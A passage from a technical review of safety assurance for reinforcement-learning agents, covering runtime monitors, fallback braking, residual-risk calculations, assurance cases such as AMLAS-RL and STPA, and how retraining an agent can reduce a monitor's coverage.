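A rule that compares the gap ahead with the car's braking distance could plausibly qualify as "possibly perfect". It takes a few lines of code, comes directly from a safety requirement, and doesn't use the agent's Q-values. Engineers could prove that the code implements the rule. The switch in a Simplex design could plausibly qualify too, if its model of the fallback is simple enough to check.

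But the proof would not cover everything that can go wrong. If the road is more slippery than the rule assumes, the alarm comes too late even though the code is correct. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a rule may match the real danger better in some situations than in others, so its accuracy is a matter of reliability rather than perfection. If the agent and the monitor share a sensor that misses a stopped vehicle once in 100,000 hours, the rate of missed failures cannot be much lower than that, however good the monitor is.

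The bound $p_A i_B$ also assumes that a correct alarm always makes the system safe. For a fallback that works with probability $r$, the bound becomes

$$p_A\,\big[\,i_B+(1-i_B)(1-r)\,\big]$$

With $p_A$ at one in 1,000, $i_B$ at 1% and $r$ at 95%, the remaining risk is about 6 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a perfect fallback. Five-sixths of the remaining risk comes from the fallback, so proving more about the monitor would hardly help.

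SMARLA does not qualify on the highway because it missed 19 crashes and is therefore known to be imperfect. This makes $i_B$ equal to 1, so the bound is $p_A$, the failure rate of the agent without a monitor. The monitor may still prevent many crashes, but the bound does not account for them. Correcting the monitor would not restore the claim, because Littlewood and Rushby require engineers to replace a supposedly perfect component entirely if its final assessment reveals a fault. Developers who retrain a learned monitor on its misses would have to start its assessment again with new evidence.

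SMARLA detected all 99 violations in Cart-Pole, but this is weak evidence that it will never miss one. Littlewood and Rushby expect a claim of perfection to be supported by a formal specification and a proof, as well as by tests without failures. SMARLA's random forest is trained on examples and has no specification of which combinations of Q-values are dangerous.

It would also be hard to show by testing alone that a learned monitor is quasi-perfect. By the zero-failure bound, the monitor would have to detect about 3,000 failures without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If the agent fails once in 10,000 episodes, collecting that many failures would take about 30 million episodes. A search could find 3,000 failures much sooner, but the different kinds of failure would not appear in the proportions that occur in use.

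A learned monitor may also miss kinds of failure that never appeared in testing. Suppose it catches 95% of failures of the kinds seen in testing, but 20% of failures in operation are of other kinds, and it misses all of those. It then misses 24% of failures overall, nearly five times the 5% measured in testing. More tests from the same simulator can't reveal this gap, because they lack the new kinds of failure too. A detector for unfamiliar situations might catch some of these failures, but only those that look unfamiliar.

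### Measuring the whole system

Testing the agent, the monitor and the fallback together avoids having to assume that their failures are independent. If the complete system completes 30,000 independent episodes, drawn from the operational profile, without a violation, its failure rate is below one in 10,000 episodes with 95% confidence. That rate includes failures from late alarms, failed recoveries and crashes caused by unnecessary interventions, as far as the simulator reproduces them.

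Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for such a comparison. They developed them for neural networks that interpret camera images, but the same definitions work for an agent. Each situation gets a safety score $R^S$ and a mission score $R^M$, which add up what happens from that point to the end of the episode. The measures are averages over the situations that occur in use:

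$$SG=\mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{\text{monitored}}-R^S_{\text{alone}}\big]$$

$$RH=\mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{\text{ideal}}-R^S_{\text{monitored}}\big]$$

$$AC=\mathbb{E}\big[R^M_{\text{alone}}-R^M_{\text{monitored}}\big]$$

Safety gain ($SG$) is the hazard the monitor removes, and residual hazard ($RH$) is what remains compared with an ideal system. Their sum is the hazard without a monitor. Availability cost ($AC$) is how much of its mission the system loses because of the monitor.

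Suppose a highway drive scores 1 if it ends safely and 0 if it crashes, and an ideal driver would have avoided all 59 crashes. With a fallback that works 80% of the time, the safety gain is 0.032 and the residual hazard is 0.027. If needless interventions caused two new crashes, the safety gain would fall to 0.030 and the residual hazard would rise to 0.029. If the false alarms came as early as the correct ones, at about step 4 of 30, and each ended the drive, they would reduce total driving time by about 4%.

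Guerin and colleagues show how much the choice of score matters. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and the car stopped if its object detector found someone in its path. A monitor also stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. They scored the monitor both on whether it caught the detector's errors and on whether it prevented accidents.

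| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the object detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, and time the car keeps moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first score, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors with little downside, but by the second it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80 percentage points. An alarm in any single frame stopped the car for the rest of the run, so even rare false alarms greatly reduced driving time. The accident figures correspond to only about eight accidents, four of which the monitor prevented. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which made accidents easier to prevent.

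Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a drone that had lost its position and had to choose a landing site from a camera image. The monitor rejected sites that looked unsafe on closer inspection. If it rejected every site, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on unsafe sites alone, but only about a third when scored on where the drone would actually come down. For some images, the monitor made the drone less safe, because it rejected a good site and the alternative was worse.

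## Building the assurance case

An estimate of the remaining risk depends on judgements that the number alone does not show, for example that the simulator resembles the road, the alarm comes in time and the brakes respond as expected. An assurance case states these judgements and the evidence for them, so that people who did not build the system can check them. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, air traffic control and medical devices already require safety cases, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

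A full assurance case can be very long. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, mentions one for air traffic control that has more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents. Complete cases for systems that learn are hard to find. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, observe that researchers who propose methods for building such cases often don't publish a whole one, so others can't easily check or extend the methods.

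### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They build a case from three elements. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car brakes within 0.2 seconds of an alarm". Evidence is factual information, such as a record of 500 brake tests. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

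The top claim, that the system is adequately safe, is too vague for any test to support. Engineers therefore make it precise and divide it into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. A claim that nobody supports becomes an assumption. Each division also needs a side claim, which is a reason to believe that the sub-claims together establish the claim above them. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their outlines for brevity, but they say that a real case would have to state and justify them. Without them, a case could hide a serious gap, because every sub-claim can be true while the top claim is false.

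A defeater is a reason why a step in the case might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. If the claim is that a monitor catches 95% of failures, a record of 19 misses in 59 crashes would rebut it. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim. If all the failures used to test the monitor came from one search, they may be too similar to show how it handles other kinds of failure. Engineers answer a defeater with more evidence, a simpler design, a narrower claim or a different argument. Bloomfield and colleagues usually judge the remaining doubt qualitatively, because methods for calculating it are still a research topic.

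Many engineers draw the case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used standard, claims are called goals and pieces of evidence are called solutions. The diagram also shows the strategy for dividing each goal into subgoals, the assumptions behind the goal, and the context in which it holds.

### A small case for a highway agent

Suppose engineers have trained a much safer version of Zolfagharian's highway agent and added a monitor and automatic braking. Their top claim is that on dry three-lane highways in daylight, the car crashes in fewer than one in 10,000 drives. The table sets out an invented assurance case for this claim. Its defeaters and answers are adapted from lists by Bloomfield and colleagues.

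| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards: the engineers have identified every important way the car could crash | Hazard analysis and expert review | Automatic braking creates a new hazard that nobody listed | Review every safety measure for failures it could cause |
| Failure rate: without the monitor, the agent would crash in fewer than 1 in 1,000 drives | 3,000 simulated drives, drawn from the operational profile, without a crash | The simulator is not realistic enough, for example because it has no pile-ups | Repeat some tests in more detailed simulators and on a test track |
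| Alarm: the monitor gives a timely alarm in at least 95% of drives that would end in a crash | Timely alarms in 59 out of 59 such drives | The agent and the monitor find the same situations difficult | Give the monitor different input data |
| Fallback: after a timely alarm, braking prevents at least 95% of crashes | 59 successful stops in 59 tests | The system sometimes takes too long to respond | Simplify the monitor, and warn when it is close to missing its deadline |
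| Operating domain: the car drives only in the stated conditions | Restrictions on route and weather, and tests of the detector for unfamiliar conditions | The car leaves the domain and nothing detects it | Add a separate claim about detecting departures, with its own tests |

The side claim has to show that these five sub-claims are enough. If the failure rate, alarm and fallback are all exactly at their limits, the crash rate is

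$$0.001\times(1-0.95\times0.95)=0.0000975$$

This is just below one in 10,000, which leaves room for needless braking to cause a crash in only one in 400,000 drives. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of drives, no more than one needless stop in 4,000 can be allowed to cause a crash. None of the five sub-claims covers crashes caused by needless braking, so the case needs a sixth, with evidence about the traffic behind the car.

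Each of the three measured sub-claims has 95% confidence, but an assessor can be only 85% confident that all three hold, because the 5% doubts may not overlap and could add up to 15%.

The alarm evidence is the hardest to collect. If the agent crashes once in 1,000 drives, the engineers need about 59,000 drives to collect 59 crashes with the different kinds in their natural proportions. Only 30,000 drives of the complete system, all without a crash, would support the top claim directly with 95% confidence. Dividing the claim is still useful because the evidence can come from different places. For example, engineers can test the brakes on a real track, where 30,000 complete drives would be impractical. Dividing the claim also helps an assessor find the weakest part of the case.

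### Doubts about the monitor

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their monitor template for a learned sensor, such as a camera system that recognises traffic lights, but much of it also applies to a learned agent. They divide the monitor into three kinds of guard. An environment guard, such as a detector for unfamiliar situations, checks whether conditions are suitable. A health guard checks the learned component for signs of trouble. SMARLA is closest to this type because it works from the agent's Q-values. A behaviour guard, such as a braking-distance rule, checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits.

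They leave machine learning out of the guards because a guard needs more assurance than the component it protects. SMARLA doesn't fit this design because its random forest is a machine learning model. The table applies some of their other defeaters to SMARLA.

| Defeater | How it applies to SMARLA | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has properly validated the guard's confidence measure | The interval around the prediction narrows as engineers add trees, even with no new information about the agent | Independent review and analysis |
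| Engineers can't fully verify a learned guard | No specification lists the dangerous combinations of Q-values | Use only verifiable algorithms, or argue that the guard is reliable rather than correct |
| Missed dangers undermine confidence in the guard | It missed 19 of 59 highway crashes | Improve the guard, or test further to learn its limits |
| An overzealous guard makes the wider system unsafe | It raised 46 false alarms in 1,000 highway drives | Analyse the balance between missed and false alarms, and simulate the whole system |
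| Tests don't cover the whole region in which the guard must work | Its training and test episodes came from the same simulator and kind of random start | More testing |

Some of these responses are too general to resolve the doubt. For example, more drives in the same simulator would not cover situations missing from it. Arguing for reliability instead of correctness is more practical, but it changes the conclusion the case can support. The engineers then need a measured miss rate and can no longer use the "possibly perfect" argument that Littlewood and Rushby developed for simple protection systems.

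The template also depends on engineers finding a region of operation that is both safe and useful. If the monitor allows only very cautious driving, the system may be safe but not worth using. If it allows everything the agent normally does, an abrupt and mistaken change in the agent's output can raise no alarm.

### An argument for agents that keep learning

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines a safety argument for systems that continue to learn in operation. A conventional safety case predicts how a system will behave and argues that certain constraints keep it safe. If the system learns, its behaviour may change and the prediction may no longer hold. Bragg and Habli therefore base their argument on the system's ability to change safely.

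Their top goal is that the system is acceptably safe. They support it with four others:

- The system is in a safe configuration.
- When it changes its behaviour in response to a reward or penalty, the change introduces no new hazard.
- If it can't change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe, although the system may do less there.

For an agent that has stopped learning, the goal about changing behaviour doesn't apply until engineers retrain it. The other goals correspond roughly to the tested agent, the transfer of control and the fallback.

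Engineers face a difficult decision about how far to restrict what the agent may learn. If they rule out some behaviours in advance, they may be able to prove before deployment that the agent will not do certain dangerous things. But the restrictions reflect the engineers' understanding of safety and could prevent the agent from finding a safer response that nobody had considered. Bragg and Habli suggest letting the agent learn in a simulator, where mistakes harm nobody, though they acknowledge that simulated and real conditions differ.

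Choosing when to enter the fail-safe state can also be hard. For example, a car might keep control until it is slow enough for a human driver to take over. This can be safer than an immediate handover, but it means that a system that has detected a problem with its own driving has to keep driving for a while.

Bragg and Habli treat the evidence for these goals as out of scope, and they leave each project to define "acceptably safe" with the people affected. Their outline can help engineers organise a case, but an assessor cannot use it to decide whether to accept a particular agent.

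### From a stop sign to a delivery vehicle

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York, is a more detailed method. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the argument. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that detects stop signs. When a sign is within 80 metres, the system must detect it correctly in at least 95% of video frames. The engineers translate this and two related requirements into a minimum score on a standard accuracy measure, then use labelled images to train and test the detector.

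This approach does not transfer directly to an agent, because nobody can label the correct action in every state. Imrie and colleagues adapted the method for reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL. The main change is in the third stage, where three plans replace the labelled datasets: one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification by an independent team. The developers don't see the verification plan while they build the agent, so they can't tune the agent to pass verification.

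*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) proposes another framework, SAFE-RL, and demonstrates it on three applications for small drones.

The example for AMLAS-RL is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo. It receives 48 distance readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

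| Stage | What the teams produce | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Three requirements, partly from a hazard study |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements in a form that developers can use | No change, because the agent controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal testing and verification | Random layouts, with an initial 500 training episodes |
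| 4. Model learning | A trained agent and internal test results | 1,000 trials by the developers |
| 5. Model verification | Independent test results | 500 general trials, 250 targeted trials and a Markov model |
| 6. Model deployment | Tests in the complete system and a log of erroneous behaviour | Not reached |

The vehicle must reach its goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions, and it may collide with the obstacle in at most 10%. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. This limit is based on the hazard study's estimate that about 20 steps in total could put the cargo at substantial risk. All three limits are far too loose for a real vehicle near people, but they are enough to illustrate the method.

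In the targeted trials, the vehicle started only 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. For the Markov model, the verification team ran another 5,000 trials and estimated how often the vehicle moved from one simplified state to another. Each state recorded the vehicle's remaining energy, its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether it was in an unsafe zone, had crashed or had reached the goal. The team then used PRISM, a program that checks the properties of such models, to calculate the probabilities.

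| Measure | Requirement | Developers' trials | General trials | Targeted trials | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 in any mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues judge that the results from the general trials and the Markov model meet the requirements, but that those from the targeted trials violate the requirements on reaching the goal and on unsafe zones. They therefore advise returning to the third stage to revise the plans.

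### What the vehicle's results establish

The decision to send the vehicle back was right, but the passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. In the general trials, the vehicle reached its goal in 304 of 500 missions (60.8%). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 65%, so the true rate could be below the required 60%. The vehicle would have had to succeed in about 64% of the 500 trials to show with 95% confidence that it met the requirement. If its true rate is 60.8%, the team would need about 10,000 trials to show this.

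The targeted result of 57.6% doesn't clearly show a failure either, though it is a good reason to investigate. Its interval runs from about 51% to 64%, and the difference from the general trials could easily be due to chance. The requirement also applies to missions in general, while the targeted trials overrepresent difficult starts. A vehicle could succeed in fewer than 60% of those trials and still meet the 60% requirement overall.

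The unsafe-zone requirement is different because it limits every mission to 20 steps in the zones. The targeted missions averaged 23.5 steps, so at least one of them violated the requirement. The general missions averaged 15.5, but that doesn't prove they all complied. If 400 missions had spent 5 steps in the zones and 100 had spent 57 or 58, the average would be about the same, but one mission in five would have exceeded the limit. The team recorded each mission's time in the zones, so it could have reported the longest time and the number of missions above 20.

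The collision evidence is stronger. In the general trials, 27 of 500 missions ended in a collision, and the interval of about 4% to 8% lies below the 10% limit. In the targeted trials, 19 of 250 missions ended in a collision, with an interval of about 5% to 12%, so the collision rate may exceed 10% when the vehicle starts close to the obstacle.

The Markov model adds less than its formal appearance suggests. The vehicle loses one unit of energy per step, so its remaining energy tracks the number of steps taken. If the model keeps every energy level separate, its overall success rate, collision rate and average time in unsafe zones are the same as those in the 5,000 trials from which the team built it. PRISM calculates these figures exactly for the model, but the model's probabilities are estimates. Even with 5,000 trials, a success rate of 60.4% has a confidence interval of about 59% to 62%,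 which includes values below the requirement.

The printed formulas also contain an error. The paper uses code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but the properties for PRISM are

$$C1:\ P[m=2]\ge 0.6,\qquad C2:\ P[m=3]\le 0.1$$

As printed, the properties require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions and reach its goal in at most 10%. The results have the correct labels, so the team probably checked the right properties and swapped the codes in the paper. The printed reward function has a similar problem, since it subtracts a penalty of −10 for a collision, which would give the agent 10 points for crashing. An assessor would need the original files to confirm that these are only misprints, because a proof of the wrong property is not evidence for the claim.

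The developers' results contain a smaller discrepancy. A collision rate of 7.56% in 1,000 trials would mean 75.6 collisions, so either the number of trials or the percentage is wrong. This hardly affects the comparison with the 10% limit, but it could prevent an assessor from tracing the result back to the trials.

### A case written after the car was built

The delivery vehicle's requirements came before its training, but Sivakumar wrote a safety case for a car that another team had already built and tested. The team had used a form of deep Q-learning to train the car, a Quanser QCar research vehicle, to cross a four-way intersection without traffic lights. During training, the other cars used strategies of varying sophistication, so the agent had to deal with both cautious and aggressive drivers.

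Sivakumar began with a hazard analysis, which produced the goals of preventing collisions and unintended acceleration. These goals led to three requirements for the agent. It must slow down if it detects another car in the collision area first, it must not cross first if it detects another car there, and it must not try to cross first if its strategy is less sophisticated than the others'. Another requirement is a success rate of at least 96% in avoiding collisions.

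The case follows only the AMLAS stages for scoping, safety requirements and deployment. It leaves out data management, model learning and model verification because the car already existed. Sivakumar concludes that AMLAS can serve as a basis for assuring a finished component. This would be useful to a company that buys an agent from a supplier, but the omitted stages would have provided independent verification results.

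The evidence comes from four scenarios at the intersection, with different mixtures of cautious and aggressive cars. All the cars crossed safely. If each scenario ran once, four successes are consistent with a collision rate of up to 53%. Showing a success rate of at least 96% with 95% confidence would take 74 independent runs without a collision.

Sivakumar also uses the same results to argue three separate claims, that the safety requirements are valid, that the car meets its performance requirements and that the agent remains safe in the complete system. Safe crossings can support the performance claim, but they can't show that 96% is a high enough target. That depends on how much harm a collision would do and how often the car meets other traffic.

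### Using a hazard analysis to choose the tests

A hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong before engineers decide what to test. A search such as STARLA can find episodes that break a requirement, but someone has to write the requirement first. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, helps with this by treating accidents as the result of inadequate control. For every control action, the analysts ask four questions:

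- Could harm follow if the action doesn't happen?
- Could harm follow if it happens when it shouldn't?
- Could it come too early or too late?
- Could it stop too soon or continue too long?

A neural network that controls a whole mission has no separate controllers to examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the mission into phases and test each one under increasingly difficult conditions. They find the causes of failures, limit where the agent may operate or change its training, and then repeat the analysis.

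The demonstration used a simulated quadrotor drone that delivers a package in a forest. The mission's phases were takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. For obstacle avoidance, the four questions led to four possible unsafe actions, such as turning too late or not sharply enough. The published results cover only the obstacle avoidance phase.

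The drone avoided a single tree in all 20 episodes without wind and in all 20 with a wind of 2.25 metres per second. It succeeded in 19 episodes at 4.5 metres per second, 11 episodes at 9 metres per second and 8 episodes at 18 metres per second. It avoided a cluster of three trees in 18 of 20 episodes without wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak, although some were too strong in wind.

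They conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles don't vary in size. Their results don't support this. Even with no wind and a single tree, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, although it didn't crash. Twenty successes out of 20 are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, and 19 out of 20 with a rate of up to 22%. They added stronger wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for later work.

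The method is more convincing as a guide to testing than as evidence of safety. It showed that obstacle avoidance deteriorates sharply between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, so a tester should concentrate the next simulations in that range. It also revealed a violated requirement that the success rate would not have shown.

### The missing claims about the monitor

None of these cases fully argues that a monitor and fallback would prevent harm. Bragg and Habli discuss warning signs that could reveal growing danger, but their case has no goal that the system detects danger in time. In AMLAS-RL, the final stage produces a log of erroneous behaviour. If the vehicle failed at that stage, the developers might add a shield in response to the log, but Imrie and colleagues don't specify an alarm or test one. Sivakumar uses results from before deployment to support the claim that the car remains safe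 throughout its operation, and describes no monitor.

Senczyszyn and colleagues come closer, because one of their safety constraints requires the system to detect when the drone is too close to an obstacle and to act before a collision. But they don't build or test a detector, even though the drone broke the distance limit often enough to provide test cases.

The template by Bloomfield and colleagues covers the guards in detail but leaves the recovery action undeveloped, because engineers can assure conventional software by established methods. Those methods can show that a braking command meets its specification, but not, by themselves, that braking will work from the states in which the agent tends to leave the car.

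Engineers can help fill this gap by applying STPA's four questions to the alarm and the fallback instead of the agent. The table shows this for SMARLA on the highway.

| Possible failure | What the case must show | Evidence from the highway experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm before a crash | The monitor misses few enough crashes | It missed 19 of 59 |
| An alarm when there is no danger | Needless interventions cause little harm | 46 false alarms in 1,000 drives, but no measure of the harm |
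| The alarm comes too late | The fallback has enough time in nearly every case | An average warning of about 3 steps, with a minimum of 1 |
| The fallback stops too soon or continues too long | Control returns to the agent only when it is safe | None, because no fallback ever took control |

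## Keeping the case valid when the agent or its environment changes

Even a complete assurance case covers only one version of the agent, one monitor and one set of conditions. Retraining changes the agent, including the Q-values that a monitor such as SMARLA was trained to interpret. Roadworks or a new speed limit change the environment. Brakes wear out, and a drifting distance sensor can make a gap look longer than it is. Drivers who come to trust the car may also switch it on in heavier traffic than the engineers expected, or take longer to respond to an alarm.

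Different changes can undermine different claims. Worn brakes don't affect the crash rate measured in a simulator, but they lengthen the stopping distance the fallback depends on. Retraining the agent can affect almost everything, including the monitor, even if the monitor's code is unchanged.

### When better training weakens the monitor

Engineers could save a lot of work by assessing the monitor once and then measuring just the crash rate of each new agent. The residual-risk formula allows this only if the monitor still prevents the same share of crashes when the agent changes.

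*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this assumption in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. The driving agent used a single network for everything from perception to control and was trained with deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. The monitor used no machine learning and had its own sensor, a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and triggered emergency braking if the gap became too short.

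The researchers saved five versions of the agent during training, C1 to C5. Each drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The first run of each scenario had no monitor and ended when the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor active. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, so that an early false alarm could not slow the car and keep it from reaching the hazard. Coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented in these replays. The table averages the published results over the four traffic levels.

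| Agent | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| C2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| C3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| C4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| C5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

The monitor made every version safer. Without it, C5 crashed 31% less often than C2, but with it, C5 crashed 13% more often. The monitor would have had to prevent 63% of C5's crashes to keep the vehicle as safe as it was with C2, but it prevented only 58%. An engineer who combined C5's unmonitored crash rate with the coverage measured on C2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the true figure. The pattern held at every traffic level.

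| Traffic | Without the monitor, C2 / C5 | Coverage, C2 / C5 | With the monitor, C2 / C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vehicles, 30 pedestrians | 0.50 / 0.29 | 76% / 57% | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| 15 vehicles, 60 pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 73% / 54% | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| 30 vehicles, 30 pedestrians | 0.69 / 0.51 | 75% / 60% | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| 30 vehicles, 60 pedestrians | 0.74 / 0.55 | 74% / 60% | 0.192 / 0.220 |

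Suppose, for example, that an agent has two kinds of crash, and the monitor is good at preventing only one of them. Retraining removes most of the crashes the monitor would have prevented and adds a few of the other kind. The table shows invented crash counts for 10,000 drives.

| Kind of crash | Monitor prevents | Old agent alone | Old agent with monitor | New agent alone | New agent with monitor |
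|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead | 90% | 80 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Car cutting in from the side | 10% | 20 | 18 | 30 | 27 |
| Total | – | 100 | 26 | 40 | 28 |

The new agent is much safer on its own, but the vehicle crashes slightly more often, and coverage falls from 74% to 30%. If the crashes with cars cutting in had stayed at 20, coverage would still have halved, to 37%, but only 19 crashes would have remained. So when coverage falls, the vehicle becomes less safe only if the new agent also causes more of the crashes that the monitor can't prevent, as Terrosi and colleagues show in their diagram.

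Their experiment shows that this can happen, but they don't claim it is common. The agent was immature, and even C5 crashed about once every 2.4 kilometres without the monitor. They report no confidence intervals, but each traffic level had 600 scenarios. If most of those ended in a crash, the fall in coverage from 76% to 57% is far too large to be due to chance, but the 4% rise in the vehicle's crash rate in the lightest traffic could easily be. The 13% rise across all four levels is harder to attribute to chance.

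The setup also prevented false alarms from causing crashes. The monitor raised them in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. At ten steps per second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds if they are evenly spread, so a real car with this monitor would often brake needlessly.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, found a similar effect with a simulated robot arm that places a cube in a tray. The monitor was a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, and it judged from a camera picture whether the arm had succeeded. The arm's controller was a script with a few adjustable parameters, not a deep reinforcement learning agent. Refitting those parameters to successful attempts raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. In some failures, the arm kept holding the cube above the tray floor. The monitor missed 31% of these failures without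 the refitting and 50% with it, probably because the cube was more often below the tray's rim, which can hide the gap from the camera. But these failures became so rare that the missed ones still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts.

In a control run, Guan and colleagues refitted the script to all its attempts, including the failures. The success rate barely changed, at 66.7%, but missed failures of this kind rose from 5.0% to 7.2% of attempts. An update can therefore weaken the monitoring without visibly changing overall performance. These figures come from one monitor, one task and one camera position.

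### Turning operation into tests

Coverage depends on both the agent and the monitor, so the pair needs new tests after an update to either. Many of these tests can come from operation. When an alarm sounds, the vehicle can save about 30 seconds of preceding states and actions, the fallback's commands, the outcome, and the software versions of the agent and monitor. AMLAS-RL's log of erroneous behaviour could be a starting point.

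A log that records only alarms leaves out every failure the monitor missed. Engineers also need records of crashes, near misses and takeovers by human drivers, and a random sample of uneventful drives. The random sample also shows how often each situation now occurs, so engineers can keep the operational profile up to date.

If the car brakes after an alarm and no crash follows, engineers can't tell from the log whether it would have crashed otherwise. They can recreate the situation in a simulator and let the agent continue without the fallback. The reconstruction will lack any vehicle that the sensors didn't detect, and other drivers might have reacted differently, so the engineers need to run each case several times, varying how the traffic around the car behaves. They can then vary the gap, the speeds and the road surface to find the range of conditions in which the problem occurs. If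 they retrain the agent on some of these cases, they need to set others aside for testing.

A monitor can raise more alarms even when the agent doesn't need retraining. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a barrier certificate, a function meant to show that a system will stay within a safe set of states. In one test system, the monitor raised alarms although the system never left that set. The certificate was out of date, and retraining it alone removed the alarms. In another system, the developers retrained both the certificate and the agent.

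Sometimes engineers should update the safeguard first. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) trained agents to steer a simulated vehicle past ten obstacles. A shield corrected any action that would bring the vehicle too close to an obstacle to stop, given the vehicle's mass and maximum braking force.

The researchers then changed the vehicle's mass and braking force. Halving the braking force doubles the real stopping distance, but the old shield still used the original value. Collisions followed, mostly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Once the shield had the new values, the collisions stopped without retraining the agent.

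Retraining then improved performance for vehicles that could accelerate harder, but otherwise made little difference. Stolz and colleagues think retraining would matter more for complex systems. They gave the shield the exact new mass and braking force. On a real car, someone would first have to notice that the brakes had worn and measure the wear.

They found that the number of interventions was a poor guide to performance. With a lighter vehicle, the shield intervened more often, but the agent did as well as before or better. A drop in interventions can also mislead, because engineers can produce one by making the alarm less sensitive. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) cautions that this can conceal declining safety. It calls for checking detection errors, delays and recovery together after any change to the policy, the monitor or the backup controller.

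After a change, engineers can rerun earlier failures and logged situations to see whether old problems have returned. Estimating the new failure rate still requires a fresh sample from the operational profile. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 episodes without a violation. At 30 seconds each, that is 250 hours of simulation, although many simulators can run in parallel.

The measures that Guerin and colleagues proposed can then show what an update has changed. Applying them to the CARLA results shows that the monitor's safety gain falls from 0.45 to 0.24 crashes per kilometre between C2 and C5, while the residual hazard rises from 0.15 to 0.17. The agent's crash rate alone would have shown only an improvement.

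### What failure-free operation adds

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 completes ten drives a day. After 30 days without a crash, the fleet has completed 300,000 drives, and the zero-failure bound puts the crash rate below one in 100,000 drives with 95% confidence. These drives took place in real traffic, so the result does not depend on a simulator. But the drives are not fully independent, because many cars may meet the same storm, and this weakens the bound.

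Now suppose that the company updates the agent every month and the fleet goes a whole year without a crash. If version $i$ has failure rate $p_i$ and completes $n_i$ drives, the probability of a clean record is

$$\prod_i(1-p_i)^{n_i}\le e^{-\sum_i n_i p_i}$$

With 95% confidence, $\sum_i n_i p_i$ is therefore below about 3. Over 3.6 million drives, this limits the average failure rate of the twelve versions to about one in 1.2 million. The newest version's rate could be higher, because nearly all the risk could come from that version. Its own 300,000 drives show only that its rate is below one in 100,000, and the next version will have no record when it is released.

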